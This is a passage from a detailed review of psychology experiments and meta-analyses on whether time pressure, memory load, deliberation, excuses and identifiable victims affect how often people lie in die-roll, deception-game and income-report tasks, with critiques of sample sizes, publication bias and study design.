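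A simple comparison of these two rates gives p = .17, which is about the result of treating each student's six decisions as independent. They are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The researchers' regressions nevertheless give a much smaller margin of error and mostly classify the difference as significant. The results also differed between the two universities. At one, the lying rate was about 5 percentage points lower after a delay. At the other, the raw rates were equal, but the rate after a delay was 2 or 3 points higher when adjusted for personal characteristics.

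The researchers' sampling adds to the doubt. They began with 324 students, found an effect at one university but not at the other, and then recruited more students at the university without an effect. Adding participants after looking at the results makes a chance finding more likely. The paper is also unclear about how long the students had to answer. According to the main text, the hurried group had 10 seconds, while the delay group had up to 30 but could answer sooner. According to the translated instructions, the hurried group had 30 seconds and the delay group had to wait 10. In either version, the "delayed" students could answer as quickly as many of the "hurried" ones. Galarza Arellano and colleagues therefore offer little evidence against the American results, though their study suggests that the effect may not appear in every population.

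### Occupying people's memory

*Limited capacity to lie* (van ’t Veer, Stel and van Beest, 2014) reports an experiment in which 173 people rolled a die three times under a cup while remembering a string of either two or eight letters. They knew one roll would count for pay, but they learned it was the first only after rolling, just before they reported it. People remembering two letters reported a mean of 4.24 for that roll. Those remembering eight reported 3.60, close to the 3.5 expected from honest reports. The groups did not differ significantly on the two unpaid rolls. They also took about the same time to report, a little over seven seconds.

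The difference of 0.64 points is slightly below 0.73, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power in groups of this size, so it may be an overestimate. A lie was also worth less to people under the heavier load, because pay depended on remembering the letters. Everyone with two letters remembered them, but only 59% of those with eight did.

In *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022) ran three further experiments in which each person rolled the die many times under different loads. In the first, 40 people reported lower numbers when they had more letters to remember, but each roll still paid only if they recalled a letter correctly, so a lie was worth less under a heavier load. The second experiment based pay on a person's memory across a whole block of rolls, which made a lie worth the same under every load. Its 46 participants again reported lower numbers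 under heavier loads (p = .032).

The third experiment, with 66 people, showed no overall effect. A heavier load reduced cheating when people could gain money but increased it when they could avoid a loss. None of the three experiments showed a significant effect once Reis and colleagues left out participants with unusually high or low reports, so the effect may depend largely on a few people who lie often.

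Noticing can't explain an effect of memory load in these experiments, because each participant made at least 90 reports and must have known after the first few rolls that high numbers paid. If the effect is real, memory load must act on something else, such as the effort of choosing a false number or of justifying it.

### Does advance knowledge explain the conflict?

Capraro, like Foerster and colleagues, objected that participants in the 2012 die-roll experiments knew the profitable answer before the clock started. The same was true of a 2012 deception game by Gunia and colleagues, in which people lied less after three minutes of contemplation than when they had to choose within 30 seconds.

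The table compares what participants knew in the main deadline experiments.

| Experiment | Known before the clock started | Hurried people compared with | Lying under time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shalvi and colleagues, die roll | High numbers pay more | People with no limit | Higher, but larger replications found no increase |
| Kandul and Naguleswaran, die roll | Pay depends on the report, which nobody can check | People with no limit | No significant difference |
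| Capraro, deception game | A false group number pays more | People who waited 30 seconds | 12.5 points lower |
| Capraro and colleagues, deception game | A false group number pays more | People who waited 30 seconds | 8.7 or 2.8 points lower |
| Konrad and colleagues, income report | Nothing about the report | People who waited 60 seconds | 12 points lower |

Advance knowledge of the chance to lie can explain why the income report differs from the die rolls. It also fits Kandul and Naguleswaran's experiment, even though participants saw the payoffs only after rolling. The instructions had already stressed that the bonus depended on the number reported, not the actual roll, and that the experimenters could not trace the roll. Participants therefore had good reason to realise beforehand that they could lie, although they still had to find out which numbers paid best.

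Advance knowledge explains the deception games less well. Capraro's participants knew that lying paid, yet those under time pressure still lied less. The experiments that found less lying under time pressure all made the comparison group wait before answering, while the die-roll experiments in the table let that group answer at any time. This difference matches the results better than advance knowledge does. In the deception games, a lie also cost another participant money, which may have separately affected the results.

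One older result supports the familiarity explanation. Foerster and colleagues asked people to report a die roll either immediately or after a short delay, and immediate reports were more honest. According to van 't Veer and colleagues, the difference disappeared when people did the task a second time. But the original experiment also used a delay, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

A direct test would use one task and randomly vary both when people learn that they could lie and how long they have to answer. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, for example, half of the participants could learn before the spin that they would later report their income and that only the report would determine their pay. The other half would learn this when the clock started, as in the original. Within each half, some people would have eight seconds to answer, some would answer at their own pace and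 some would have to wait a minute. If the effect occurs because people need time to notice that they can lie, a deadline should reduce lying only among those who learned when the clock started. If the forced wait explains the effect, people who wait should lie more than people who answer at their own pace in both halves.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose surprised participants lie at the original rates of 23% and 35%, and forewarned ones lie at 48% with or without a deadline, since that was roughly the rate among people who had noticed the opportunity. Researchers would then need about 490 low-income participants in each of these four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that the deadline matters more for surprised people. Including the two groups that answer at their own pace, the total is almost 3,000, nearly ten times as many as Konrad and colleagues analysed.

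## Does thinking supply excuses for cheating?

People who notice a chance to cheat may turn it down because they want to think of themselves as honest. More time could strengthen their resolve or help them find a self-serving justification. The customer in the coffee shop would not take $15 from the till, but might decide after a moment's thought that the mistake was the cashier's and that the company can afford it.

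### How an excuse can make cheating easier

The argument is that people want both to get the money and to feel honest, so they look for a way to read the facts or the rule that makes the profitable choice seem acceptable. They then cheat as much as that reading allows. Someone who rolled a 2 and then a 5 might decide that the order of the rolls hardly matters and report the 5, but would find it harder to justify reporting a 6 they never rolled.

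The idea that thinking supplies excuses draws on research into motivated reasoning, in which people's wishes influence how they search for and judge evidence. Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct reasons that seem sensible. More time may help them find such a reason, but it may also let them notice that a reason is weak. Kunda also held that people who want to be accurate choose different ways of thinking from people who want a particular answer, so her theory does not imply that more thought always leads to more excuses.

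Mazar, Amir and Ariely applied a similar idea to cheating in 2008. According to their theory of self-concept maintenance, people cheat for profit only as much as they can while still seeing themselves as honest. This would explain why many participants claim a little more than they earned but less than they could get away with. But they may also hold back for other reasons, such as fear that a perfect score will look suspicious.

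People can also find an excuse after they have cheated. *Self-Serving Justifications* (2015) distinguishes excuses that make a violation seem acceptable in advance from excuses that relieve the discomfort afterwards. Only an excuse found in advance can cause the cheating, so asking cheaters later for their reasons reveals little about why they cheated.

Some excuses rest on things that never happened. Effron et al. (2024), in *Motivated counterfactual thinking and moral inconsistency*, point out that imagining an alternative is easier than collecting facts, that nobody can rerun history to disprove it, and that more alternatives than facts may be useful as excuses. The customer could reason that the shop would have kept the money if the mistake had gone the other way. But if excuses are this easy to invent, people may not need long to find one.

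### Do moral reminders reduce cheating?

Mazar and colleagues tested their theory by trying to make dishonesty harder to overlook. Before solving matrix puzzles, some participants recalled the Ten Commandments and others recalled ten books they had read in high school. Among those who could cheat, people who had recalled the commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles than people who had recalled books. The researchers took this as a sign that the reminder had made it harder to cheat and still feel honest.

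Independent tests are especially valuable in this field because journals have retracted several of its prominent papers. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) presents results from 25 laboratories that repeated the experiment with 5,786 people, following the same preregistered plan. The main analysis covered 19 of the laboratories and 4,674 people. Participants who could cheat claimed 0.11 more puzzles after the moral reminder than after the neutral task, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. The theory predicts fewer claimed puzzles after the reminder, but even a reduction of 0.09 would be only about a sixteenth of the original effect.

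The replication removes a well-known piece of support for self-concept maintenance but does not refute the whole theory. Recalling the commandments may fail to make people think about their own honesty a few minutes later. The experiment also did not give anyone an excuse to cheat or take one away, but other researchers have varied excuses more directly.

### Rolls that do not count

*Justified ethicality* (Shalvi, Dana and colleagues, 2011) compared the one-roll version of the die-under-cup task with the three-roll version, in which only the first roll counts. People lied less when they saw only one roll. They also judged a lie less unethical if the reported number had come up on one of the extra rolls. The researchers concluded that the extra rolls let people take the money and still feel honest.

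Later evidence partly supports the effect on cheating. In their 2025 review, Shalvi and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of die-roll studies with 44,390 participants, in which people who rolled several times reported higher numbers than people who rolled once. Those studies were not designed to test the effect of rolling more than once, so other differences between them could explain the gap. Online experiments have produced mixed results.

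One of these, *Strategic curiosity*, recorded the true outcome of a virtual die for 1,559 people. The average report was 3.95 in the group that rolled once and 4.17 in the group that rolled three times. Two other groups could roll as often as they liked, and the researchers found no significant difference across the four. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the first two groups runs from roughly zero to 0.46 points, so the extra rolls may still have had a small effect.

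The details fit the excuse explanation poorly. Most liars reported a 6, whatever they had rolled. In the three-roll group, the highest number a person saw on the extra rolls was almost uncorrelated (.04) with how far they inflated their report. If people were reporting numbers from the extra rolls, those who saw a high one should have inflated their reports more.

Clist and Hong (2025), in *Dishonesty and justifications*, tested the borrowing idea by asking people to report an unpaid second roll as well as the first. Someone who rolls a 2 and then a 5 and swaps them would report the 5 as the paid roll and the 2 as the unpaid one. If everyone swapped whenever the second roll was higher, the paid number would average 4.47 and the unpaid one 2.53. Their preregistered tests strongly rejected swapping. They also showed that the predicted pattern of reports can appear even when people have no extra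 roll. The resemblance to best-of-three reporting in the 2011 experiments is therefore weak evidence of what people were thinking.

Clist and Hong accept that extra rolls may slightly encourage cheating, but they don't think swapping is the reason. In an earlier version of their paper, *Why do we lie?* (2019), they argued that people dislike looking like liars to others, and dislike it more the bigger the lie appears. Self-concept maintenance, by contrast, is about how people see themselves.

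Another online experiment, *Doing wrong and feeling moral*, measured that self-image. The 88 participants who rolled several times cheated more than the 167 who rolled once, but the two groups rated their own morality about equally. The researchers found no support for self-concept maintenance and suggested that reputation and beliefs about what others do might explain the difference in cheating. But equal ratings are hard to interpret, because an excuse that worked perfectly would leave cheaters feeling as moral as anyone else.

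### Ambiguity and avoiding information

Excuses can also come from uncertainty about the facts. Pittarello, Leib and colleagues (2015), in *Justifications Shape Ethical Blind Spots*, showed people a cross on a screen and then several dice. Participants had to report the number on the die closest to where the cross had been, and that number determined their pay. The second-closest die showed either a higher number, which made it tempting, or a lower one. When it was unclear which die was closest, people tended to make mistakes that increased their pay. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the tempting die.

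Some of these people may have known the right answer and used the ambiguity as an excuse. Others may have looked at the higher number and sincerely judged it to be closer. In that case, the bias affected how they saw the numbers, before they reasoned about whether a lie was acceptable, and more time might reduce the error by letting them check.

Shalvi and colleagues describe an older experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues in which participants chose whether they or someone else would do an unpleasant task, and could toss a coin to decide. Among those who said they had used the coin, about 85% reported a result in their own favour, compared with the 50% expected from a fair coin. Because the result was private, people could appear fair by tossing the coin and still ignore a result they didn't like.

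In 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang studied ignorance as an excuse for selfish choices. Participants in their dictator game could take $6 and leave another person $1, or take $5 and leave $5. When both people's payoffs were visible, 74% chose the equal split. In another version, participants saw only their own payoffs. The $6 option was equally likely to leave the other person with less or more than the $5 option would, and participants could find out which with one free click. About 44% did not click. When the hidden payoffs matched those in the first version, 63% took the $6, compared with 26% when all payoffs were visible from the start.

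The samples were small, with 19 decision-makers in the visible version, 32 in the hidden one and only 16 behind the 63% figure. Nobody in the game lied or broke a rule, either. Still, the experiment complicates the claim that thinking supplies excuses. "I didn't know" works as an excuse only for someone who hasn't looked into the matter, so careful deliberation could remove that excuse.

### Thinking for three minutes

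Experiments that change how people think without giving them an excuse have had mixed results. Gunia, Wang and colleagues (2012) found that contemplation made people more likely to tell the truth. In their deception game, which Trang (2011) describes for the Kellogg School of Management, some participants spent three minutes thinking about whether to lie, and some decided immediately. Others exchanged one email with an anonymous stranger who claimed to be facing the same decision and planned to act either honestly or selfishly.

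About 84% of the people who contemplated or heard from an honest stranger told the truth, compared with 53% of those who chose immediately or heard from a selfish one. Each percentage combines two conditions, so the 31-point gap does not measure the effect of three minutes of thought alone, although Gunia said that contemplation and conversation had equally strong effects.

Truth-tellers described their decision as a moral matter, and liars described theirs as a matter of self-interest. This fits the idea that contemplation brings moral considerations to mind, but people may have chosen descriptions that suited what they had done. The instruction to think for three minutes could itself have suggested that the choice was morally important. But telling people to think does not reliably make them honest, since Capraro's participants who had to think carefully for at least 30 seconds lied more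 than those in a hurry.

### Thinking like a calculator

Zhong (2011), in *The Ethical Dangers of Deliberative Decision Making*, reached the opposite conclusion to Gunia and colleagues. He ran three experiments, which according to Social Science Space (2013) covered deception and then charitable giving. In an interview with the Rotman School of Management, Zhong said he changed how people were thinking by having one group do sums and the other answer questions about their feelings, such as how they felt when thinking about George W. Bush. Everyone then played a game in which they could lie, and those who had done sums lied more.

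A blog post, *Ethical Dangers of Deliberative Decision Making* (2023), reproduces a 2011 summary in which 68.2% of people in a deliberative mindset were willing to lie, compared with 36.4% of those thinking intuitively. These percentages match 15 out of 22 people and 8 out of 22. If the groups were that small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 4 to 60 percentage points. Zhong said he had repeated the finding several times, which is stronger evidence than any single comparison of this size.

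Excuses are part of Zhong's explanation. He gave the example of a finance chief who feels bad about misreporting earnings. If the chief has learned to ignore his feelings, a little deliberation will produce plenty of reasons why misreporting is a good idea. But the example combines two possible effects of calculation. It might help people find reasons to lie, or it might dull the guilt that would have stopped them, in which case they would not need a reason. The difference in lying between the groups is consistent with either effect. It could also come from the comparison group, if questions about feelings made people more honest than usual.

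Wang, Zhong and Murnighan (2014), in *The social and ethical consequences of a calculative mindset*, used a more neutral comparison. In each of their first four experiments, people did either a calculation task or a similar task without calculation, then made a seemingly unrelated decision. Those who had calculated kept more money for themselves in a dictator game. They also behaved less ethically in a modified ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer.

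A fifth experiment tested whether calculation works by weakening emotional reactions and encouraging people to judge actions by their consequences. It also tested a possible remedy, showing people family photographs before the task. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Number Crunching May Make People More Selfish*, people who saw the photographs were slightly less selfish, but the difference was not statistically significant.

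Long Wang and Keith Murnighan worked on both the contemplation experiment and the calculation experiments. Both treatments can be called "deliberation", but they differ, so the results do not contradict each other. Gunia's participants spent three minutes thinking about whether to lie. The participants who calculated practised a style of thinking on an unrelated task and got no extra time for the decision itself.

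### Weeks to find a reason

Excuses may take more than a few minutes to develop. In *Compensatory Ethics*, Zhong, Ku and colleagues (2010) gave 141 business students 12 short stories in which a person could gain at someone else's expense. For each story, the students ranked four possible actions. They did this for four stories straight away, four more after two weeks, and the last four after a month. The researchers asked them to think about the remaining stories between sessions, and expected their answers to be more ethical with more time.

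The answers instead became slightly less ethical. The decline across the three sessions was not statistically significant (p = .11), but the score fell by about 0.02 standard deviations with each successive story (p = .02), or roughly 0.2 from the first of the 12 stories to the last.

Students with more time to think about a story had also answered more stories already, so the design can't separate the effect of time from the effect of order. The researchers came to favour another explanation, that an ethical choice makes people feel entitled to a less ethical one next. They acknowledged that chance variation could produce some of the same pattern, since people with an extreme first score tend to score closer to the average on the next. Students reported thinking about the stories for 1.3 hours on average, with a range of zero to ten, and those who reported more time did not give significantly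 less ethical answers. The choices were also hypothetical, so a student could appear honest without giving anything up.

### Does extra time produce the excuses?

Time to think increases cheating through excuses only if people find more excuses when they have longer to think, and having an excuse makes them more likely to cheat. Experiments with extra rolls or ambiguous dice test only whether an excuse leads to cheating, because the experimenter has already provided it. A participant who has just seen a 6 on the second roll probably needs little time to think of using it. Experiments that change only the time can't show whether excuses are the cause. If people cheat more after a delay, they may have found an excuse, but they may also have noticed the opportunity or stopped feeling guilty.

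Varying both the time people have to think and the availability of an excuse would give a better test. If time increases cheating by helping people find excuses, a delay should have the largest effect when a plausible excuse exists but takes some thought to find. When no excuse is available, the delay should make little difference, or even reduce cheating if people use it to control themselves.

Shalvi and colleagues' 2012 experiments come close to this design, but they randomised only the time, not the number of rolls. Among hurried students who rolled once, those who reported higher numbers felt worse after the task (correlation .48). No such link appeared among students who rolled three times. Shalvi and colleagues suggest that lying feels bad when people have no excuse for it. This is a clue, but it comes from 36 students, and the experimenters did not know which of them had lied.

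Galarza Arellano and colleagues varied how much time students in Lima had and what the students learned about their peers' decisions. Hearing that others lie could serve as an excuse. But the fast and slow conditions overlapped so much that the study cannot show whether an excuse has more influence on people who have longer to think.

The email conversations in Gunia's experiment are more informative. People who wrote to a selfish stranger had a pause before deciding, just like those who wrote to an honest one, but they were much less likely to tell the truth. So what people considered during the pause mattered, not only how long it was. They may have taken the selfish message as an excuse, or as a sign of what others considered normal. Either way, the reason came from someone else, so the result does not show that people would have thought of it alone.

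Bicchieri, Dimant and Sonderegger (2019) tested whether people create excuses for themselves. Before a private die roll, participants estimated either how most people in an earlier session had behaved or what most of them thought was right. Only some participants knew that they would soon have a chance to lie for money. Knowing this made them more inclined to believe that lying was common, but it did not change how strongly they thought others disapproved of it. Because the researchers controlled who knew, this is good evidence that temptation can distort a belief in a way that helps excuse a lie. But they did not vary how long people had to think, so the distortion may have been a quick, convenient guess rather than the product of deliberation.

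## What do the meta-analyses find, and does a visible victim change the answer?

A common excuse for cheating is that nobody gets hurt. This is easier to believe when the money comes from a research budget than from another participant. The coffee shop customer might feel differently about keeping the $15 if the cashier had to repay it from her own wages. Köbis and colleagues therefore did a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into an average, to test whether intuition affects lying differently when there is an identifiable victim.

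The researchers ran two analyses, one of how many people lie (73 comparisons, 12,711 people) and one of how much they lie (50 comparisons, 6,473 people). More than 40% of the results were unpublished at the time. The researchers called a victim concrete if the lie harmed an identifiable person, and abstract if it harmed something vaguer, such as the research budget. Of the 73 comparisons in the first analysis, 57 had an abstract victim and 16 a concrete one.

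### How many people lie

The first analysis compares the share of liars in an intuitive condition with the share in a control condition. The odds of lying are the number of people who lied divided by the number who did not, so if 30 people in 100 lie, the odds are 30/70, or 0.43. The odds ratio is the odds in the intuitive condition divided by the odds in the control condition. The researchers report its natural logarithm, the log odds ratio, which is zero if the odds are equal and positive if people lie more under intuition.

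For abstract victims, the average log odds ratio was 0.38, or an odds ratio of 1.46. If 30% of the control group lie, intuition raises the odds of lying from 0.43 to 0.63, and the share of liars to about 38.5%. The table applies the same conversion to the other averages. Its last two rows cover only the most precise tenth of the comparisons.

| Comparisons | Number | Average log odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Liars under intuition if 30% lie in the control group |
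|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73 | 0.28 (0.09 to 0.47) | 36.2% |
| Abstract victim | 57 | 0.38 (0.18 to 0.59) | 38.5% |
| Concrete victim | 16 | −0.04 (−0.44 to 0.37) | 29.2% |
| Abstract victim, most precise | 3 | 0.45 (0.04 to 0.85) | 40.2% |
| Concrete victim, most precise | 4 | −0.41 (−0.56 to −0.25) | 22.1% |

Results vary widely between studies, so these averages are a poor guide to what will happen in any particular task. Köbis and colleagues estimate that about 70% of the variation reflects real differences rather than chance. For abstract victims, they expect 95% of effects to fall between −0.86 and 1.63. From a baseline of 30% liars, that range means between 15% and 69% would lie under intuition. If the true effects follow a bell curve, as the method assumes, intuition would reduce lying in about a quarter of situations with an abstract victim.

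The difference between the two kinds of victim is also uncertain, since it just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .052). The confidence interval for concrete victims reaches 0.37, so intuition could increase lying almost as much with concrete victims as it does on average with abstract ones. The type of victim also explains little of the disagreement between studies. Accounting for it lowers the estimated variance of the true effects only from 0.42 to 0.39.

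### How much people lie

The second analysis scores dishonesty from 0, for complete honesty, to 1, for the largest possible lie. Someone who claims to have solved four out of five unsolvable puzzles scores 0.8. With an abstract victim, people in the intuitive condition scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, which would be about 0.4 points on a fair die. With a concrete victim, they scored 0.08 standard deviations lower. But that figure comes from only five comparisons with 392 people, and its confidence interval runs from −0.43 to 0.27.

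The score averages over everyone, including honest people, so it rises if liars tell bigger lies or if more people lie. The second analysis therefore partly repeats the first and cannot show that intuition makes individual lies bigger.

### What went into the averages

Of the 73 comparisons, 30 used depletion and only 14 used time pressure. The overall result therefore reflects people who were tired, hungry or short of sleep more than people in a hurry, and much of it depends on the disputed idea of ego depletion.

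The mix of methods also differs between the two kinds of victim. At least five of the 16 concrete-victim comparisons used time pressure, so at most nine of the 57 abstract-victim comparisons did. Most of the deception games had a concrete victim, while die rolls and self-scored puzzles usually had an abstract one. An apparent effect of the victim could therefore come from the task or from how experimenters limited deliberation.

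The next table shows how some of the best-known experiments enter the first analysis. The numbers of liars in the die-roll experiments are estimates.

| Experiment | Victim | Liars, intuitive condition | Liars, comparison condition | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shalvi and colleagues, three rolls | Abstract | 5 of 34 | 1 of 38 | 1.85 |
| Shalvi and colleagues, one roll | Abstract | 3 of 39 | 2 of 33 | 0.26 |
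| Konrad and colleagues, income report | Abstract | 43 of 188 | 41 of 117 | −0.60 |
| van ’t Veer and colleagues, memory load | Abstract | 1 of 87 | 10 of 86 | −2.43 |
| Capraro, deception game | Concrete | 215 of 497 | 288 of 516 | −0.50 |
| Zhong, deception game | Concrete | 8 of 22 | 15 of 22 | −1.32 |
| Gunia and colleagues, deception game | Concrete | 15 of 34 | 4 of 30 | 1.64 |

The results of these experiments do not consistently depend on whether there is a visible victim. Konrad's participants took money from a research budget, yet they lied less when hurried. Gunia's participants could lie at another person's expense, and 44% did so in the intuitive condition, against 13% in the comparison condition. This difference separates the effect of contemplation from that of the email conversations, but it comes from only 64 people.

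The analysis includes both die-roll experiments from 2012, but not the two large replications, which came out later. It includes only a 17-person pilot from the replication project. The two replications found no effect, and adding them would barely change an average of 57 comparisons, but it would change an average of the time-pressure experiments alone much more.

Köbis and colleagues repeated the first analysis with only the seven most precise comparisons, which include about a third of all participants. In these, intuition increased lying when the victim was abstract and reduced it when the victim was concrete (p < .0001 for the difference).

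However, all four concrete-victim comparisons in this subset are versions of the deception game that Capraro and his colleagues ran, in which people type their group number. All four also have a compulsory 30-second wait in the comparison condition. Their close agreement shows that the result repeats in that game, but not that it extends to other situations with a victim. The evidence that people are intuitively honest towards a concrete victim depends heavily on this one experimental design. Without these four, the average for the other 12 concrete-victim comparisons would be roughly 0.14, with a confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.7.

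### Do small studies inflate the result?

Köbis and colleagues used several methods to look for signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer significant results, and got different answers from the two analyses.

In the analysis of how many people lie, significant results were not reliably more common among published studies than among unpublished ones (p = .33). The researchers also recalculated the average effect as they added comparisons one at a time, from most to least precise. If small studies inflate the average, it should rise as they are added. For abstract victims, it fell from 0.80 with only the most precise comparison to 0.38 with the full set, so the researchers concluded that small studies reduce the effect.

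That conclusion depends on where the series starts. The average drops to 0.13 after the six most precise comparisons, with a confidence interval that includes zero. It then climbs to 0.44 by the 35th comparison and ends at 0.38. So apart from the first few comparisons, less precise studies push the average up. For concrete victims, the average starts at −0.50 and moves towards zero as smaller studies are added.

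The analysis of how much people lie shows clearer signs of bias. The odds of publication were 5.3 times as high for significant results as for non-significant ones (p = .016). For abstract victims, the 14 most precise comparisons average zero, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.08. Adding the other 31 raises the average to 0.26. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge this pattern and name publication bias as one possible cause. Small studies may also use stronger treatments, but the 0.26 average is much less secure than its p-value (below .0001) suggests.

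Another check is whether, among the significant results, very small p-values are more common than values just under .05, as they should be when studies detect a real effect. They are in both analyses, which suggests that at least some of the effects are real. But the estimated average power of the significant studies in the first analysis is only 36%, so an exact repeat of one of them would reach significance about one time in three. The researchers had also recalculated most of the p-values from the original data, so this check can't be used to tell whether the original authors chose their analyses to get a significant result.

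### Why a victim might matter

Köbis and colleagues proposed the social-harm account to explain the difference between abstract and concrete victims. It assumes that people have a selfish impulse to lie for money and a social impulse to avoid hurting others. When the loss falls on a research budget, only the selfish impulse is at work, so people lie more when they rely on intuition. When another person would lose money, the social impulse opposes the selfish one and may cancel or even outweigh it.

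The account draws on the social heuristics hypothesis about everyday habits. It could reconcile the Will and Grace accounts, since each could be right about a different kind of victim. But the social impulse may be weaker than, equal to or stronger than the selfish one, so the account fits almost any result with a concrete victim, as long as intuition increases lying less than it does with an abstract victim. Testing it properly requires experiments that vary both the kind of victim and the way people decide.

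Pitesa, Thau and Pillutla ran such experiments in 2013. As Cheng and colleagues describe them, some participants first did a task meant to wear down their self-control. Everyone then had a chance to cheat for money, which they took from a jar themselves. In the concrete-victim condition, they knew that other participants would be paid from the same jar, so taking too much could leave less for someone else. Participants who had done the tiring task cheated less when another person would lose money than when nobody else would. The others showed no such difference.

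Each group had only 22 to 26 people. In Köbis's data, when there was a concrete victim, depletion lowered the share of liars from 42% to 27% in one experiment and from 58% to 35% in the other. When the victim was abstract, it raised the share from 88% to 92% and from 65% to 77%. All four changes are in the direction the account predicts, but none is statistically significant by itself. The researchers also did not preregister the experiments, and their treatment relied on ego depletion.

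### A preregistered test with a deadline

Cheng and colleagues tested the account with time pressure instead. Participants in China played an online version of the three-roll die task on their phones and earned 1 yuan for each point they reported for the first roll. The program never produced a 6 on that roll, so everyone could earn more by cheating. It also recorded every roll, so the researchers could identify each false report.

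In the concrete-victim condition, participants believed they were sharing 7 yuan with another player, who would receive whatever they did not take. The other player did not exist. In the abstract-victim condition, participants played alone. Half of the participants in each condition had 13 seconds to roll and report, and the other half had no time limit. The analysis covered 191 people in each of the four groups.

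| Who loses from a lie | Cheated with a 13-second deadline | Cheated with no deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant (concrete victim) | 30.9% | 29.3% |
| Nobody identifiable (abstract victim) | 23.0% | 20.4% |

The deadline did not significantly change cheating with either kind of victim. The social-harm account predicts that a deadline will increase cheating when the victim is abstract and reduce it, or at least increase it less, when the victim is concrete. Cheng and colleagues found no sign of this interaction (p = .81). They calculated that the data were about four times as likely under a model in which neither the deadline nor the victim mattered as under one that included both and their interaction.

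The deadline was mild, though. Participants took an average of 10.4 seconds with it and 14.1 seconds without it, only about a second longer than the deadline allowed. On a five-point scale, they rated the time pressure they felt at an average of 2.65 with the deadline and 2.39 without it.

The exclusions are another weakness, because they removed a third of the sample. Of the 1,151 people recruited, 190 did not finish, 186 had missing data from the die task and 11 reported a lower number than they had rolled. The researchers had planned these exclusions, but if people dropped out for different reasons in different conditions, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

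The study was also too small to rule out the effects in the meta-analysis. The researchers aimed to detect an interaction with an odds ratio of about 1.5 (a log odds ratio of 0.41), which is almost the same as the gap between abstract and concrete victims in Köbis's analysis. But the confidence interval for their interaction runs from an odds ratio of 0.48 to 1.78, which implies that a study of this size would detect such an interaction only about one time in four. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 4,000 people. Similarly, if the average effect for abstract victims held here, the deadline would have raised cheating from 20.4% to about 27%. The observed rate was 23.0%, with a margin of error that includes both that increase and no increase.

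The clearest result, which nobody had predicted, was that participants cheated more when another person would lose, at about 30% compared with 22% when they played alone. This undermines the assumption that a visible victim holds people back. It does not directly contradict the social-harm account, which concerns how the victim changes the effect of intuition.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that sharing a fixed sum may have felt like a competition, in which trying to win seemed acceptable. A lie could also look like a way to avoid an unfair split, since an honest participant who rolled a 1 would get 1 yuan and leave the other player 6. The victim may have seemed unreal, too. Participants in the concrete-victim condition rated the harm their result did to someone else at only 2.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.3 for those who played alone.

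### A victim in the next room

*Intuition or Deliberation?* tested adolescents with a more vivid victim and found the pattern that the social-harm account predicts. Each participant met another person, actually an assistant, before they went to separate rooms. Participants then did the spot-the-difference task. In the victim rounds, participants won the reward if they said they had found three differences, and the other person got it if they said they hadn't.

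Participants answered twice about each pair of pictures. They gave the first answer within 1.2 seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, then saw the pictures again and thought for at least three seconds before giving the second. They made fewer false claims in their quick answers than in their slow ones when there was a victim, but more when there wasn't. Both differences were significant.

The quick answer always came first, however, so the experiment can't separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of answering again. Participants saw the outcome of their first answer, and some may have treated the second as a chance to change a result they disliked. Seeing more clearly on the second viewing could explain why false claims fell without a victim, but not why they rose with one. The researchers had also selected the 80 participants from 481 adolescents for being especially honest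 or especially dishonest, so the result can't show how a typical group would behave. It is still a reason to test the account again with a victim whom participants have met.

### Honesty as self-protection

Capraro (2024), in *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, offers a different explanation for people's intuitive behaviour. His meta-analysis covers truth-telling, cooperation, altruism, moral rules, and how people reward or punish others. He concludes that intuition favours self-protective habits, in which people avoid being harmed, dislike getting less than others, and avoid harming others, especially when they could put themselves at risk by doing so.

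Under the social-harm account, people spare a concrete victim because they don't want to hurt someone. Under Capraro's theory, they may also do so because, in everyday life, a person they have cheated can retaliate, whereas a research budget can't. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying whether the victim can retaliate. If self-protection matters, hurried people should be more honest towards a victim who can than towards one who can't. The dislike of getting less than others might also explain why Cheng's participants cheated more when an honest low roll would have left most of the money to another player, although the deadline did not strengthen that tendency.

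Another possible explanation is that finding the profitable lie takes effort. Margoni, Nava and colleagues (2026), in *Stable intuition and the rise of deliberative prosociality in childhood*, which Capraro co-wrote, summarise the research on adults. They report that intuition increases lying when the victim is abstract but not when the victim is concrete, and that it promotes honesty when working out which answer pays most takes effort. Capraro's deception games contribute the most evidence for intuitive honesty towards concrete victims, but they combine a concrete victim with a profitable answer that appears only after the clock starts. They therefore cannot show which of the two features makes hurried people more honest.

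Margoni and colleagues ran a deception game with children in Milan aged 3 to 10. Each child privately learned whether they were in the green or the yellow group, then had to say which. Lying got the child three candies and a partner one, and telling the truth reversed the amounts. Some children had to answer within 10 seconds, and others had to wait at least 10 seconds before answering.

At age 3, time pressure lowered the estimated rate of lying by 41 percentage points. By age 9 the difference had disappeared, with a confidence interval from 7 points less lying to 9 points more. The partner stood to lose candies at every age, so having a victim cannot explain why the effect faded. Very young children may need the extra time to work out that lying about the colour earns more candies, while older children may see it at once. But attitudes to lying may also change with age. The experiment also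 had no group of children who answered at their own pace.

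## Does deliberation act differently on honest people and on cheaters?

Most of the experiments described so far measure the average effect of a deadline or a delay. That average can be misleading if people differ in what they do without thinking. In the coffee shop, one customer may pocket the $15 automatically and need time to stop himself, while another may start to point out the mistake but, with a moment to think, decide to keep the money.

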